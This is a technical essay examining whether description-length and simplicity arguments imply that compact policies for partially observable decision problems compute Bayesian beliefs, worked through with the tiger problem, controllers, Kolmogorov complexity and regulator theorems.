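# Do simplicity and description-length arguments show that compressed policies compute beliefs?

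## Policies, histories, beliefs and description length

An agent that sees only part of its environment has to choose its actions based on what it has observed and done so far. It might store a list that gives an action for every possible past and look up its own past there. Or it might keep a running estimate of what it cannot see, revise the estimate as evidence comes in, and act on that. Both designs can produce exactly the same behaviour. But according to one family of arguments, they differ greatly in size: the list becomes enormous while the estimator stays small, so a process that favours short descriptions, small memories or simple neural networks will tend to produce agents that estimate. If this is right, one can infer from an agent's competence and compactness that it has something like beliefs. The inference draws on two fields that rarely overlap, the control of partially observed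 systems and the theory of data compression.

### Acting on partial information

The standard model of the agent's situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, introduce it with a robot that has to find its way around an office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn and sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be nearly certain that it stands in the north-east corner of some floor and have no idea whether that floor is the fourth or the seventh. Formally, a POMDP consists of six things:

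- S, a finite set of states of the world;
- A, a finite set of actions;
- T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′;
- R(s, a), the expected immediate reward for taking action a in state s;
- Ω, a finite set of observations;
- O(s′, a, o), the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The states have the Markov property, which means that given the present state and action, earlier events don't help predict what comes next. The agent never sees the state, only the observations. It aims to maximize the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps or over an endless run in which later rewards count for less. In this model, the agent's designer knows all the probabilities but not which state the world is in.

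An agent's history is everything it has observed and done so far. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, define a policy as a mapping from histories to actions. This is the most general definition possible, because the history contains all the information the agent could act on. But a policy in this sense is only a function, and the definition does not specify how an agent stores or calculates it. The number of possible histories also grows quickly with length. With two possible observations at each step, there are 1,024 observation sequences of length ten and more than a million of length twenty, before counting the agent's possible actions.

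### The belief and its update

The belief, b, is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, so that b(s) is the probability that the world is now in state s. When the agent takes action a and observes o, Bayes' rule turns the old belief b into a new one, b′:

b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) · Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum uses the old belief and the dynamics to give the probability of arriving at s′, added up over every state the world could have been in before. The factor O(s′, a, o) weights this by how probable the observation was in s′. The denominator is the overall probability of the observation under the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to 1. A belief filter applies this formula after every action and observation. It uses only the previous belief, the last action and the latest observation, so the rest of the history doesn't have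 to be stored.

Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra's tiger problem is small enough to work through by hand. An agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other, and both arrangements are equally likely. The agent can open a door or listen. Its reward is 10 for opening the door with the prize, −100 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening. Listening doesn't move the tiger, and it produces a noise from the left or right that comes from the tiger's side 85% of the time. Once the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a door chosen at random.

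Let b be the probability that the tiger is on the left, at first 0.5. The agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Since listening moves nothing, the sum in the update formula leaves the old belief as it was, and the new belief is

0.85 × 0.5 / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second noise from the left gives

0.85 × 0.85 / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second noise had come from the right, the belief would have gone back to exactly 0.5. Each noise from the left multiplies the odds on "left" by 17/3, and each noise from the right divides them by 17/3. The belief therefore depends only on the number of noises from the left minus the number from the right, and not on their order or total.

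The belief determines the expected reward of opening a door. At 0.5, opening either door has an expected reward of −45. At 0.85, opening the right-hand door is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is still worse than the −1 for listening again. At 0.97 it is worth about +6.7. An agent with a single decision left should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. For the endless, discounted version of the problem, the solution that Kaelbling and colleagues computed is a simple rule: the agent listens until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, then opens the opposite door.

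### Beliefs suffice for good action

The agent in the tiger problem can act on its belief alone, and the same is true in other POMDPs. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general theorem that, in problems with a fixed number of steps, some policy that chooses each action as a function of the current belief does as well as the best policy that uses the entire history. The proof works backwards from the last step. The expected reward of an action, given the history, is an average of R(s, a) weighted by the belief, so it depends on the history only through the belief. The same is true of the probability of the next observation, and the next belief follows from the current one by the update formula. So at each step, the best action and the value of taking it are functions of the belief. The POMDP has become an ordinary decision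 process whose states are the agent's beliefs, which the agent can see. The same holds for discounted problems with no final step. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, is among the early sources of this idea.

This theorem guarantees that an optimal policy of the form "action as a function of belief" exists, but not that an agent must hold beliefs to act optimally. A belief is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary that loses nothing relevant, but it is not the only one. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2015) also list the complete history, which is trivially correct. An agent with an unlimited list of histories can therefore act optimally without estimating anything.

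The belief also has less trivial alternatives. Sinha and Mahajan (2024), in *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, define an information state as any summary of the history that meets two conditions. Together with the chosen action, it must determine the expected reward and the probabilities of the summary's next value. An agent can act on an information state without losing performance. The belief is one such summary, but some classes of problem, including some models of machine repair, have simpler ones. In the tiger problem, the number of noises from the left minus the number from the right, reset to zero whenever a door opens, meets both conditions because it determines the belief. Sinha and Mahajan also note that the belief depends on a correct model of the environment, so an agent that learns from rewards without such a model cannot compute it.

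Remembering only which state is most probable is not enough, however. Kaelbling and colleagues argue that an agent also has to take account of how unsure it is, and the tiger problem supports them. The most probable state is the same after one noise from the left as after two, but the agent should keep listening after one and open a door after two. Acting well in this problem therefore requires some graded measure of evidence, though whether that measure has to be a probability is a separate question.

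### Forms a policy can take

A policy is only a function, so it can be written in several forms. The argument from description length is about these forms, three of which recur throughout.

A history table lists every history with an action for each. Kaelbling and colleagues draw it as a tree. The top node holds the first action, a branch leads from there to a further node for each possible observation, and so on down to the last step. With two observations, a tree for ten steps has 1,023 nodes, and each further step roughly doubles it. (The tree can leave out histories that contain actions the policy would never take.)

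A belief filter maintains the belief, and a decision rule turns it into an action. Krishnamurthy shows that for problems with a fixed number of steps, the space of beliefs at each step divides into a finite number of flat-sided regions, each with a single best action. In the tiger problem with one decision left, boundaries at 0.1 and 0.9 separate three regions, where the best actions are opening the left door, listening, and opening the right door, respectively.

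A finite-state controller has a fixed number of memory states. Each state specifies an action and, for each observation, the next memory state. Hansen's *An Improved Policy Iteration Algorithm for Partially Observable MDPs* uses this as its basic representation of a policy and points out that an agent can run it without maintaining a belief. For the tiger problem, five memory states are enough. In three of them the agent listens, for surpluses of −1, 0 and +1, and in the other two it opens the left or the right door. The agent only has to keep track of which state it is in. Kaelbling and colleagues obtained this controller by solving the problem in terms of beliefs and then extracting the controller from the solution, so the planner used probabilities but the agent running the controller does not.

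Hansen notes that some POMDPs have no optimal controller with finitely many memory states, but his algorithm finds a finite-state controller whose performance is within any given tolerance of the optimum. On ten test problems, the controllers it found had from a few to several hundred memory states.

### Kolmogorov complexity and minimum description length

The most general measure of the length of such forms is Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then halts. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. One repeats 0001 throughout, and a one-line loop can print it. Another records tosses of a fair coin, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the sequence itself can print it. A history table may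 resemble either sequence. If its entries follow a rule, a short program can regenerate the whole table, however many rows it has.

The definition extends from strings to functions, where K(f) is the length of the shortest program that computes f (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*). Changing the programming language changes the value by at most a constant that is the same for all objects. K is also uncomputable, so no program can take an arbitrary object and return its shortest description.

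Kolmogorov complexity, K, is a property of the function from histories to actions, so a history table and a belief filter that choose the same action after every history have the same K, even though the two descriptions differ in length. Low K means that some short program for the policy exists. This alone does not show whether the agent runs that program or how the program works.

K also has no place for error, whereas real agents and real models are usually a little wrong. Minimum description length, or MDL, adds the missing term. In the two-part version that Grünwald describes, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

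L(H) + L(D | H).

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis. L(D | H) is the number of bits needed to state the data given the hypothesis, which for a probabilistic hypothesis is −log₂ P(D | H). If the hypothesis gives the data a probability of one in eight, L(D | H) is three bits. Grünwald's standard example is fitting a curve to points. A high-degree polynomial can pass through every point but takes many bits to state, while a straight line takes few bits to state but leaves large deviations to record. The sum L(H) + L(D | H) is smallest somewhere in between. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) describes this tradeoff using a sender who transmits a model's parameters and then the data. A longer description of the parameters is worth sending only if it shortens the description of the data by more bits than it adds. Shaw and colleagues combine the two notions by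 using K(f) as the length of the hypothesis.

When the two-part code is applied to agents, the hypothesis is a policy and the second term measures its mistakes. If the data record someone else's good decisions, this term is the number of bits needed to correct the policy wherever it would have decided differently. If the aim is reward, the natural measure is regret, the shortfall from the best achievable performance. Someone then has to choose how many bits a unit of lost reward is worth, and that choice can determine which policy is selected. If it is worth few enough bits, the selected policy for the tiger problem is "always listen", which is extremely short, loses 1 at every step and needs no belief.

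### Program length, memory and running time

A policy can be simple in at least three ways. It can have a short description (program length), carry little information from one step to the next (memory), or do little calculation at each step (running time). The forms described above differ considerably on these three measures.

| Form of policy | What the program must contain | What the agent carries between steps | Work at each step |
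|---|---|---|---|
| History table | An action for every history | The history, or its place in the tree | One look-up |
| Belief filter with decision rule | The probabilities in T and O, the update formula and the rule | A probability for each state but one | About N² multiplications for N states, then the rule |
| Finite-state controller | For each memory state, an action and an arrow for each observation | The label of the current memory state | One look-up |

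A small change to the tiger problem shows that a policy can need more memory without needing a much longer program. Kaelbling and colleagues found that when listening is right only 65% of the time, instead of 85%, the agent must hear the tiger five more times on one side than on the other before it should act. A counter that runs from −5 to +5 has eleven memory states, where the original needed five. Yet the program for the belief filter hardly changes, since only the accuracy and the boundaries of the decision rule are different. The controller's program need not grow much either, if its author writes "count up to five" instead of listing every arrow. Kaelbling and colleagues add that nobody knows a general bound on the optimal controller's size in terms of the problem's size.

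Program length is an even worse guide to running time. A short program could contain only the POMDP's probabilities and an instruction to search for the best action from scratch at every step, but it would take far too long to run on any sizable problem. According to Krishnamurthy, the number of pieces in an exact solution can grow doubly exponentially with the number of steps, and solving POMDPs is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. Ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, K, does not take running time or memory into account. Shaw and colleagues use a variant that admits only programs that halt within separate limits on steps and storage. As the limits loosen, the variant's value falls towards K.

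Sinha and Mahajan describe belief filtering as computationally heavy, even in approximate form, and difficult to fit onto the embedded hardware that robots use. Showing that belief filters have short programs therefore gives no reason to expect them where the pressure is to use less memory or run faster.

### The argument in five premises

With these notions in place, the argument from compactness to belief runs as follows.

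1. **Good action must depend on the history.** In the tiger problem an agent that ignores what it has heard can do no better than listen for ever. But the premise is not true of every environment. Boutilier and colleagues describe two extremes at which it fails. An agent that sees the state in full can act on what it sees now, and an agent that sees nothing can do no better than a fixed sequence of actions chosen in advance.

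2. **Selection favours policies that are shorter or use less memory.** Selection here means whatever process produces the agent, be it design, training or evolution. The POMDP supplies no such pressure, because its rewards depend on states and actions and take no account of the size of the program. Nor does a preference for short solutions ensure that the process finds them. On one algorithmic task Shaw and colleagues built a training objective that did rank a compact, well-generalising network above its rivals, and standard optimisers starting from random weights failed to reach it.

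3. **A history table is far longer than a filter with its decision rule.** The doubling of the tree at each step makes this plausible for long tasks. For short ones it can be false. A two-step task with two observations needs a table of three entries, while a filter for the same task might have to store thousands of probabilities if there are a hundred hidden states. Even for the tiger problem the bit counts depend on how many steps the table has to cover.

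4. **Nothing else that performs as well is shorter than the filter.** This is a claim about all possible programs, and since K is uncomputable no general procedure can check it. Beating the history table is not enough to establish it. The tiger problem offers a rival at once in the controller that counts to two, which stores no probabilities and never multiplies anything.

5. **What is selected therefore computes beliefs in a sense that matters.** Here a great deal hangs on the word "computes". The counter's five values, from −2 to +2, correspond one to one with the beliefs 0.03, 0.15, 0.5, 0.85 and 0.97. Someone who takes that correspondence to be enough can welcome the counter as a belief tracker, and it then ceases to be a counterexample to the fourth premise, but the conclusion has shrunk to something that a tally of noises satisfies. Someone who asks for explicit probabilities and a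 Bayesian update gets a much more interesting conclusion, and has to explain why selection for shortness would not have stopped at the counter.

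## What it means for a policy to compute beliefs

Whether the tiger problem's five-state counter computes beliefs depends on what "computes" means, and there are at least four possible definitions. All four use a memory state m and a decoder D. The memory state is either everything an agent carries from one step to the next or a part of it that an investigator picks out. The decoder is a function that maps m to a probability distribution over hidden states.

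### Four senses

1. **The belief is recoverable.** Some decoder turns the memory state into the correct belief after every history. Two histories with different beliefs therefore never share a memory state.
2. **The memory state holds nothing but the belief.** The agent meets sense 1 and also gives the same memory state to any two histories with the same belief. Memory states and beliefs then correspond one to one.
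3. **The memory state changes as Bayes' rule requires.** The agent meets sense 1, and if U is its own update, then D(U(m, a, o)) = Bayes(D(m), a, o) for every possible observation. Updating the memory and then decoding it gives the same belief as decoding it and then applying Bayes' rule. The decoder must also do a fixed amount of work, however long the history.
4. **The agent acts through the memory state.** If someone overwrites the state with one that decodes to a different belief, and leaves everything else alone, the agent switches to the action that suits the new belief. The decoder is limited as in sense 3.

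The senses are ordered roughly from weak to strong, but meeting a later sense does not guarantee meeting every earlier one. For example, a filter that also stores the time meets senses 1, 3 and 4 but fails sense 2, because it assigns different states to histories that differ only in length.

The equation in sense 3 follows *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021), which calls D an interpretation map. One of the paper's examples is a machine that stores only k, the number of inputs of one kind minus the number of the other. If each input points to the truth 75% of the time, the decoder is D(k) = 1/(1 + 3⁻ᵏ). For the tiger's 85% noises, 17/3 replaces 3. Adding one to k then has the same effect as multiplying the odds by 17/3, so the tiger counter meets sense 3 without multiplying anything. It also meets the other three senses.

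Requiring stored probabilities would exclude the counter, but it would also exclude much ordinary Bayesian statistics. A program that estimates a coin's bias can store counts of heads and tails and add one to the matching count after each toss. Virgo and colleagues point out that such schemes are useful precisely because the program never has to apply Bayes' rule explicitly while it runs.

Sense 3 limits how much work the decoder can do because the equation alone adds nothing to sense 1. If D gives the correct belief after every history, it also gives the correct belief one step later, which is by definition the Bayesian update of the previous belief. An agent that only appended each observation to a log would satisfy the equation, but the decoder would do all the inference.

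Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, show how serious this problem is for neural networks. They prove that if a network solves a task, any algorithm for the task can be matched to it by a sufficiently complicated map, so that interventions on the network mirror interventions on the algorithm. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information in the input. In an experiment, they used flexible maps to match language models with random weights to a simple algorithm for naming the person who receives something in a sentence. The match was perfect, although the models could not do the task.

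The theorem guarantees only that a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Even so, senses 3 and 4 are not very informative until someone restricts the decoder, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the restriction. Neuroscientists commonly allow only linear maps, which some researchers consider too permissive and others too strict, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025). Limiting the decoder to a fixed amount of computation per decoding is looser, but it still excludes the log.

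The philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) reach something close to sense 4 from a different starting point. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, they propose four requirements for a belief-like state in a language model: accuracy, coherence, uniformity across subjects, and use. One test of use is to alter the activations that seem to mark a statement as true and see whether the model's answers get worse. They don't require anything like sense 3, because they leave open how a model's beliefs at one time should relate to its later beliefs. By contrast, the definition in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) covers both updating and action. A machine can be interpreted as solving a POMDP if the beliefs assigned to its states update by Bayes' rule and its action in each state is optimal for the assigned belief.

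### Four programs with one behaviour

Four programs can all follow the counter's policy in the tiger problem for twenty steps, opening a door once there have been two more noises from one side than from the other.

- The recorder keeps a log of every action and noise. At each step it applies Bayes' rule to the whole log from the beginning, chooses an action from the resulting belief, and discards the belief.
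- The table-builder begins by applying a short counting rule to every possible history and storing the action for each, which takes about a million entries. After that it keeps only its place in the table and looks actions up.
- The path-summer also keeps a log, but plans afresh at each step. For every path the hidden state could have taken, it works out the joint probability of that path and the noises heard. It multiplies this by the reward each action would bring, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total.
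- The filter carries forward a single number, the probability that the tiger is on the left.

The path-summer never computes a posterior. Suppose it has heard two noises so far, both from the left. The hidden path with the tiger on the left has weight 0.5 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.361, and the only other path, with the tiger on the right, has weight 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.15 ≈ 0.011. The weighted rewards total about 2.49 for opening the right-hand door, −0.37 for listening and −36.01 for opening the left-hand door. A filter would divide both weights by their sum to get the posterior probabilities, 0.97 and 0.03. This division would rescale all three totals by the same factor, so it can't change which is largest. The same holds in any POMDP, even when a planner looks further ahead, because the divisor is the probability of the history so far, which doesn't depend on the next action.

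| Program | Sense 1 | Sense 2 | Sense 3 | Sense 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder | Yes | No | No | Only within a step |
| Table-builder | Yes | No | No | No |
| Path-summer | Yes | No | No | Only within a step, through unnormalised weights |
| Filter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

All four programs meet sense 1, because a complete log, or a place in a table of histories, determines the belief. Only the filter meets sense 2, because it holds the same number, 0.85, after left-right-left and right-left-left, while each of the other three programs holds a different record for each history. Those three also fail sense 3, since a decoder would have to go through the entire record to find the belief.

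Sense 4 separates the programs further. If someone changes the recorder's belief from 0.85 to 0.97 just before it acts, the recorder opens a door. If it hasn't opened a door by the next step, it recomputes the belief from the log and the change is lost. The path-summer's weights behave the same way. The table-builder has no such quantity to change. Moving it to another place in the table changes its action, but only a decoder that reads whole histories can connect that place with a belief.

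Real networks also show these differences. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared recurrent networks with exact Bayesian solutions on 14 small prediction and gambling tasks. They tested whether each system could simulate the other, meaning that some map between their states preserves both transitions and outputs. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (2025) uses the same test. The Bayesian solutions simulated the trained networks well, but the reverse was not always true. Mikulik and colleagues suspect that the networks distinguish heads-tails-heads from tails-heads-heads, although both lead to the same belief, which would be a failure of sense 2. In the gambling tasks, even the states of untrained networks mapped closely onto Bayesian ones, probably because a large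 random network gives almost every history its own state, much as a log does. An agent may therefore pass a test for sense 1 just by remembering its history.

### What follows for the fifth premise

Kolmogorov complexity, K, is a property of the policy, not of the program that implements it, so we can't use it to determine which of the four programs an agent runs or whether the agent computes beliefs in sense 2, 3 or 4.

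Even if selection strongly favours short programs, it can separate filters, recorders and table-builders by only a roughly constant number of bits, which depends on the programming language. The shortest program for any policy becomes a table-builder if we add a loop that runs it on every history up to the last step, stores the answers, and then looks them up. This adds only the length of the loop and the few bits needed to state the number of steps. Similar additions turn a filter into a recorder. Memory separates the designs much more sharply, since the filter stores one number while the recorder's log grows at every step and the table has about a million entries.

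To support the premise, a short description of the policy therefore has to be combined with a limit on memory, facts about how the agent was built, or an examination of its workings. Even an examination of its workings may be inconclusive. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks trained on the same arithmetic task learn different algorithms. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) finds that several algorithms can pass the same causal tests on a single network.

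### A theorem that gives every successful regulator beliefs

A weaker way to attribute beliefs requires only that an observer could consistently describe the agent as having them. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, prove that this is possible for every agent that succeeds at a regulation task. Their title refers to Conant and Ashby's 1970 claim that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. An earlier paper, *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025), assumed that the controller fully observes the system it controls, but the newer theorem does not need this assumption.

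In this deterministic setting, an agent in state x takes action r(x). The environment moves from y to a new state y′ and produces a sensor value s, and the agent then moves to state u(x, s). An observer chooses a good set G of pairs (x, y) that count as success. The agent is a good regulator if G has a non-empty subset R that the combined system never leaves once inside.

In this theorem, beliefs are possibilistic, meaning that a belief is a set of states the environment might be in, with no probabilities attached. After the agent acts and receives a sensor value, the ideal new belief contains every state that could have followed from a state in the old set and would have produced that sensor value. The agent may also forget, meaning its new belief can be any larger set that contains the ideal one.

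The proof reads the beliefs off R. When the agent is in state x, the observer attributes to it the belief

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

If y is in ψ(x), then the pair (x, y) is in R. The system never leaves R, so the next pair (x′, y′) is also in R, which means that y′ is in ψ(x′). The new belief therefore contains every state that the ideal update would keep. The converse also holds, so the sets that the system never leaves correspond exactly to the consistent ways of attributing such beliefs. Since R lies inside G, the agent also always "believes" that its goal is met.

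Suppose, for example, that a thermostat has to keep a room between 19 and 25 degrees. The temperature rises by one degree per step with the heater on and falls by one with it off. The sensor reads "cold" at 20 or below and "warm" at 21 or above, and the thermostat turns the heater on after "cold" and off after "warm". The largest possible R pairs "on" with 19 to 24 degrees and "off" with 20 to 25. With this R, the thermostat in its "on" state believes that the temperature is somewhere from 19 to 24. But R could also contain only the pairs (on, 20) and (off, 21), because the system never leaves that set. With this smaller R, the same thermostat is always certain of the exact temperature.

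Virgo and colleagues discuss an even simpler regulator, a doorstop. It has one state, no sensors and no dynamics, and it works just by staying in place. The theorem still allows an observer to attribute to it a detailed model of its surroundings and a belief that their state is in R. Because the doorstop has only one state, this belief never changes. They call this interpretation trivial and doubt that anyone should take it seriously. The theorem allows the agent's model to be the true environment but does not require it, and a simpler model may make more practical sense. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose attributed beliefs would change substantially with each clue.

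This notion of belief is too permissive to support the argument from compactness. It applies to every successful regulator, including one that runs an enormous history table, so a preference for short policies would play no part in reaching the conclusion. It can also miss what matters for action. In the tiger problem a noise from either side is always possible wherever the tiger is, so a possibilistic belief would remain "left or right" however many noises the agent heard. (The authors say that extending the theorem to environments with chance is not straightforward.)

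Requiring exact Bayesian updating is stricter but still leaves a lot of freedom. Virgo and colleagues showed in 2021 that if a finite machine can move from any state to any other on every input, it has only trivial interpretations, with the same belief in every state. But an unlimited counter has infinitely many non-trivial interpretations, since its updates fit noises with any accuracy from 75% to 85%. Requiring optimal actions, as Biehl and Virgo do, narrows the range. With the tiger problem's rewards, a counter that acts on a surplus of two cannot be interpreted as assuming 65% accuracy, because the optimal policy at that accuracy waits for a surplus of five.

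If the observer may choose the goal and environment freely, requiring a policy to be optimal rules out very little. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some environment and goal. The environment can be one in which any departure from what the system does makes success permanently impossible. They call the result a kind of "no-go theorem" for recognising agents by their behaviour. However, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, give a memory-limited example in which the best policy has no attributed beliefs that update consistently in their Bayesian sense.

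Virgo and colleagues accept that beliefs in their sense belong partly to the observer, who decides where the agent ends, what it is trying to do and how it does it. They think the system alone doesn't settle which interpretation is correct, and that the answer may depend on something outside it, such as what its designer intended. They argue that interpretation still isn't arbitrary, because it has to fit the system's dynamics, and the patterns that make it fit are real. They also see the trivial cases as a strength. Researchers have built many simple robots that do their jobs with no apparent model, which looked like counterexamples to Conant and Ashby. The new account treats these robots as regulators whose models are more or less trivial.

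The account has no way to rank interpretations, though Virgo and colleagues suggest that numerical measures might provide one. Description length is an obvious candidate. Each interpretation could be scored by the number of bits it saves in predicting what the system does, minus the number needed to describe its model and decoder. The interpretation that gives the doorstop an elaborate model of its surroundings would score poorly, because the model would take many bits to describe and wouldn't help predict what the doorstop does.

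## The length of a belief filter and of a history table

The third premise, that a history table is far longer than a belief filter with its decision rule, can be checked largely by counting. The table is shorter than the filter only for short tasks. In the tiger problem, the five-state counter is shorter than both except for the shortest runs.

### The size of the table

Take a deterministic policy for a run of n steps, with |Ω| possible observations and |A| possible actions. The table doesn't have to list the agent's past actions, because the policy and the observations together determine them. It needs one entry for every sequence of observations that could precede an action: a single entry for the first action, |Ω| entries for the second, |Ω|² for the third, and so on. The total is

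1 + |Ω| + |Ω|² + … + |Ω|ⁿ⁻¹ = (|Ω|ⁿ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1).

If the entries are in a fixed order, a history's place in the list identifies it, so each entry needs only the log₂|A| bits that specify an action. In the tiger problem, which has three actions, an entry takes about 1.585 bits. With two possible observations at each step, a table for ten steps has 1,023 entries and takes about 1,620 bits, and one for twenty steps has 1,048,575 entries and takes about 1.66 million bits. Because of this growth, *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999) calls it infeasible to store general policies as tables.

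Most policies, though, have no program much shorter than their table. The tiger problem has 3¹⁰²³ ten-step policies, far more than there are short programs, so fewer than one in 100,000 has a program even 20 bits shorter. The premise therefore holds only if good policies are exceptions, and a general argument shows that some of them are.

### An upper bound from a model and a solver

Let M be a POMDP together with its starting belief, and let π* be an optimal policy for n steps of it. Then

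K(π*) ≤ K(M) + K(n) + c,

where c is the same for every M and n. The proof is a program in three parts. The first part generates M, the second generates n, and the third is a solver that works for any POMDP. Given a history, the solver starts from the initial belief and applies the update formula once for each action and observation, which yields the current belief b. With k steps left, it calculates the value of each action a as

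Qₖ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + Σₒ Pr(o | a, b) Vₖ₋₁(b′).

Here b′ is the belief that would follow from a and o, Vₖ(b) is the largest Qₖ(b, a) over all actions a, and V₀ is zero. The first sum is the expected immediate reward, and the second is the expected value of acting optimally afterwards. Kaelbling and colleagues use the same recursion with a discount factor. The solver calls itself until no steps remain and then returns the action with the highest value.

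The horizon adds very little to this bound. A few dozen bits are enough to state that a task lasts a million steps, whereas each further step multiplies the size of the table by |Ω|. (Running the program may take impossibly long, but K ignores running time.)

The constant c has to include the solver because K(M) covers only data, and a program still has to calculate an action from the listed probabilities and rewards. The solver is the same for every POMDP, so its length is constant, but that length can still be large compared with a small problem. A terse solver in Python takes about 300 characters, or 2,100 bits at seven bits per character. In a language with a built-in command for solving POMDPs, it would take only a few characters.

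Leaving out the division in Bayes' rule is one way to keep the solver short. The resulting program, like the path-summer, never computes a posterior, so even the program used to prove the bound need not contain a belief in the literal sense.

The bound also covers only the optimal policy that the solver returns. If the tiger agent had two identical ways of listening, any pattern of choices between them would be optimal, including one copied from a record of coin tosses. A ten-step policy with such a pattern would almost certainly take hundreds of bits to describe.

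M also does not have to be the true model, because any POMDP with the same optimal policy gives a valid bound. Suppose the tiger's noises were accurate 7/8 of the time instead of 85%. In an endless run, waiting for a surplus of two would still be the best rule of its kind, earning about 1.5 per step on average, compared with about 1.1 for a surplus of three and a loss for a surplus of one. In binary, 7/8 takes three digits, while 0.85 never terminates. Selecting purely for length would therefore favor the false accuracy, and the filter's belief after one noise would be 0.875 instead of the correct 0.85.

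### Where the two lengths cross

The model and solver together are shorter than the table when

log₂|A| × (|Ω|ⁿ − 1) / (|Ω| − 1) > L(M) + L(n) + c.

L is the length in whatever encoding the program uses, and c now counts only the code that the solver needs beyond what a table lookup needs. Since n is an exponent on the left, the break-even horizon grows only with the logarithm of the right-hand side. With two possible observations, doubling the number of bits in the model delays break-even by about one step.

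For the tiger problem, M has 18 free numbers: six transition probabilities, six observation probabilities and six rewards. At eight bits each, they take 144 bits. With the solver, the starting belief and a few bits for sizes and horizon, the whole program takes about 2,300 bits. The code for looking up a table entry is about 50 characters, or 340 bits. Including that code, the table takes about 1,960 bits for ten steps and 3,590 for eleven. In this encoding, the table is therefore shorter than the program for runs of up to ten steps.

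In a complicated world, the table stays shorter than the model for more steps. With a hundred hidden states, three actions and no pattern in the dynamics, the model needs 29,700 transition probabilities and takes about 243,000 bits. A table for two possible observations is shorter than that up to seventeen steps. But the number of states matters less than how irregular the dynamics are. If the hundred states are squares on a grid and the same movement rule applies to each, the model may need hardly more bits than the tiger's.

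History tables can also be shorter than belief filters when few histories are possible. Suppose only the unknown starting state is random. That state and the policy then determine everything the agent will observe, so there are never more possible histories of a given length than there are states, and the table grows linearly with the number of steps instead of exponentially. With 1,000 states and four actions, each step adds at most 2,000 bits of actions, plus some marks to show where the tree branches. The filter needs about 40,000 bits for an irregular list of transitions, plus the descriptions of the observations, the rewards and the solver. The table can therefore stay shorter for ten steps or more.

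### The cost of the decision rule

The bound includes a solver because a filter alone yields a belief, not an action. A designer could store the decision rule explicitly instead, but the rule may be much longer than the filter.

The difficulty comes from the shape of the value function, which gives the best achievable reward from each belief. Krishnamurthy shows that with finitely many steps left, the function consists of flat pieces, each belonging to one plan for the remaining steps. Each piece for k steps combines an action with a choice of one piece for k − 1 steps for each observation, so m pieces produce up to |A| × m^|Ω| new ones. In the tiger problem, the maximum numbers of pieces for one to four steps are 3, 27, 2,187 and more than 14 million, while the history table for four steps has fifteen entries. The explicit rule can be so much larger because it covers every possible starting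 belief instead of the single one covered by the table.

Most of these pieces are usually useless. With two steps left in the tiger problem, Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 plans are best for some belief. All five begin by listening, so the decision rule for that step is "listen". In the discounted version, the pattern of useful plans had stopped changing by the time 56 steps were left. Krishnamurthy gives conditions under which a problem with two states and two actions needs only a single threshold on the belief. In the worst case, however, none of the pieces can be dropped, and their number grows doubly exponentially with the horizon. A solver can regenerate the pieces it needs instead of storing them, so K(π*) stays within the bound however many there are. The alternative to the table in the third premise is therefore a model with a solver, or a filter whose decision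 rule happens to be simple.

### The tiger controller in bits

The counter's decision rule is as simple as they come. Kaelbling and colleagues first derived a larger controller that could start from any belief, then removed the nodes that an agent starting at 0.5 never reaches. The five that remain stand for surpluses from −2 to +2. In a plain encoding, each node needs log₂ 3 bits for its action and log₂ 5 bits for each of its two arrows, so the total is

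5 × (1.585 + 2 × 2.322) ≈ 31 bits.

The code that follows the arrows takes about as many characters as the code for looking up a table entry. Adding it gives these approximate totals for the tiger problem:

| Form of policy | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| History table | 390 bits | 1,960 bits | 1,660,000 bits |
| Model with general solver | 2,300 bits | 2,300 bits | 2,300 bits |
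| Five-state controller | 370 bits | 370 bits | 370 bits |

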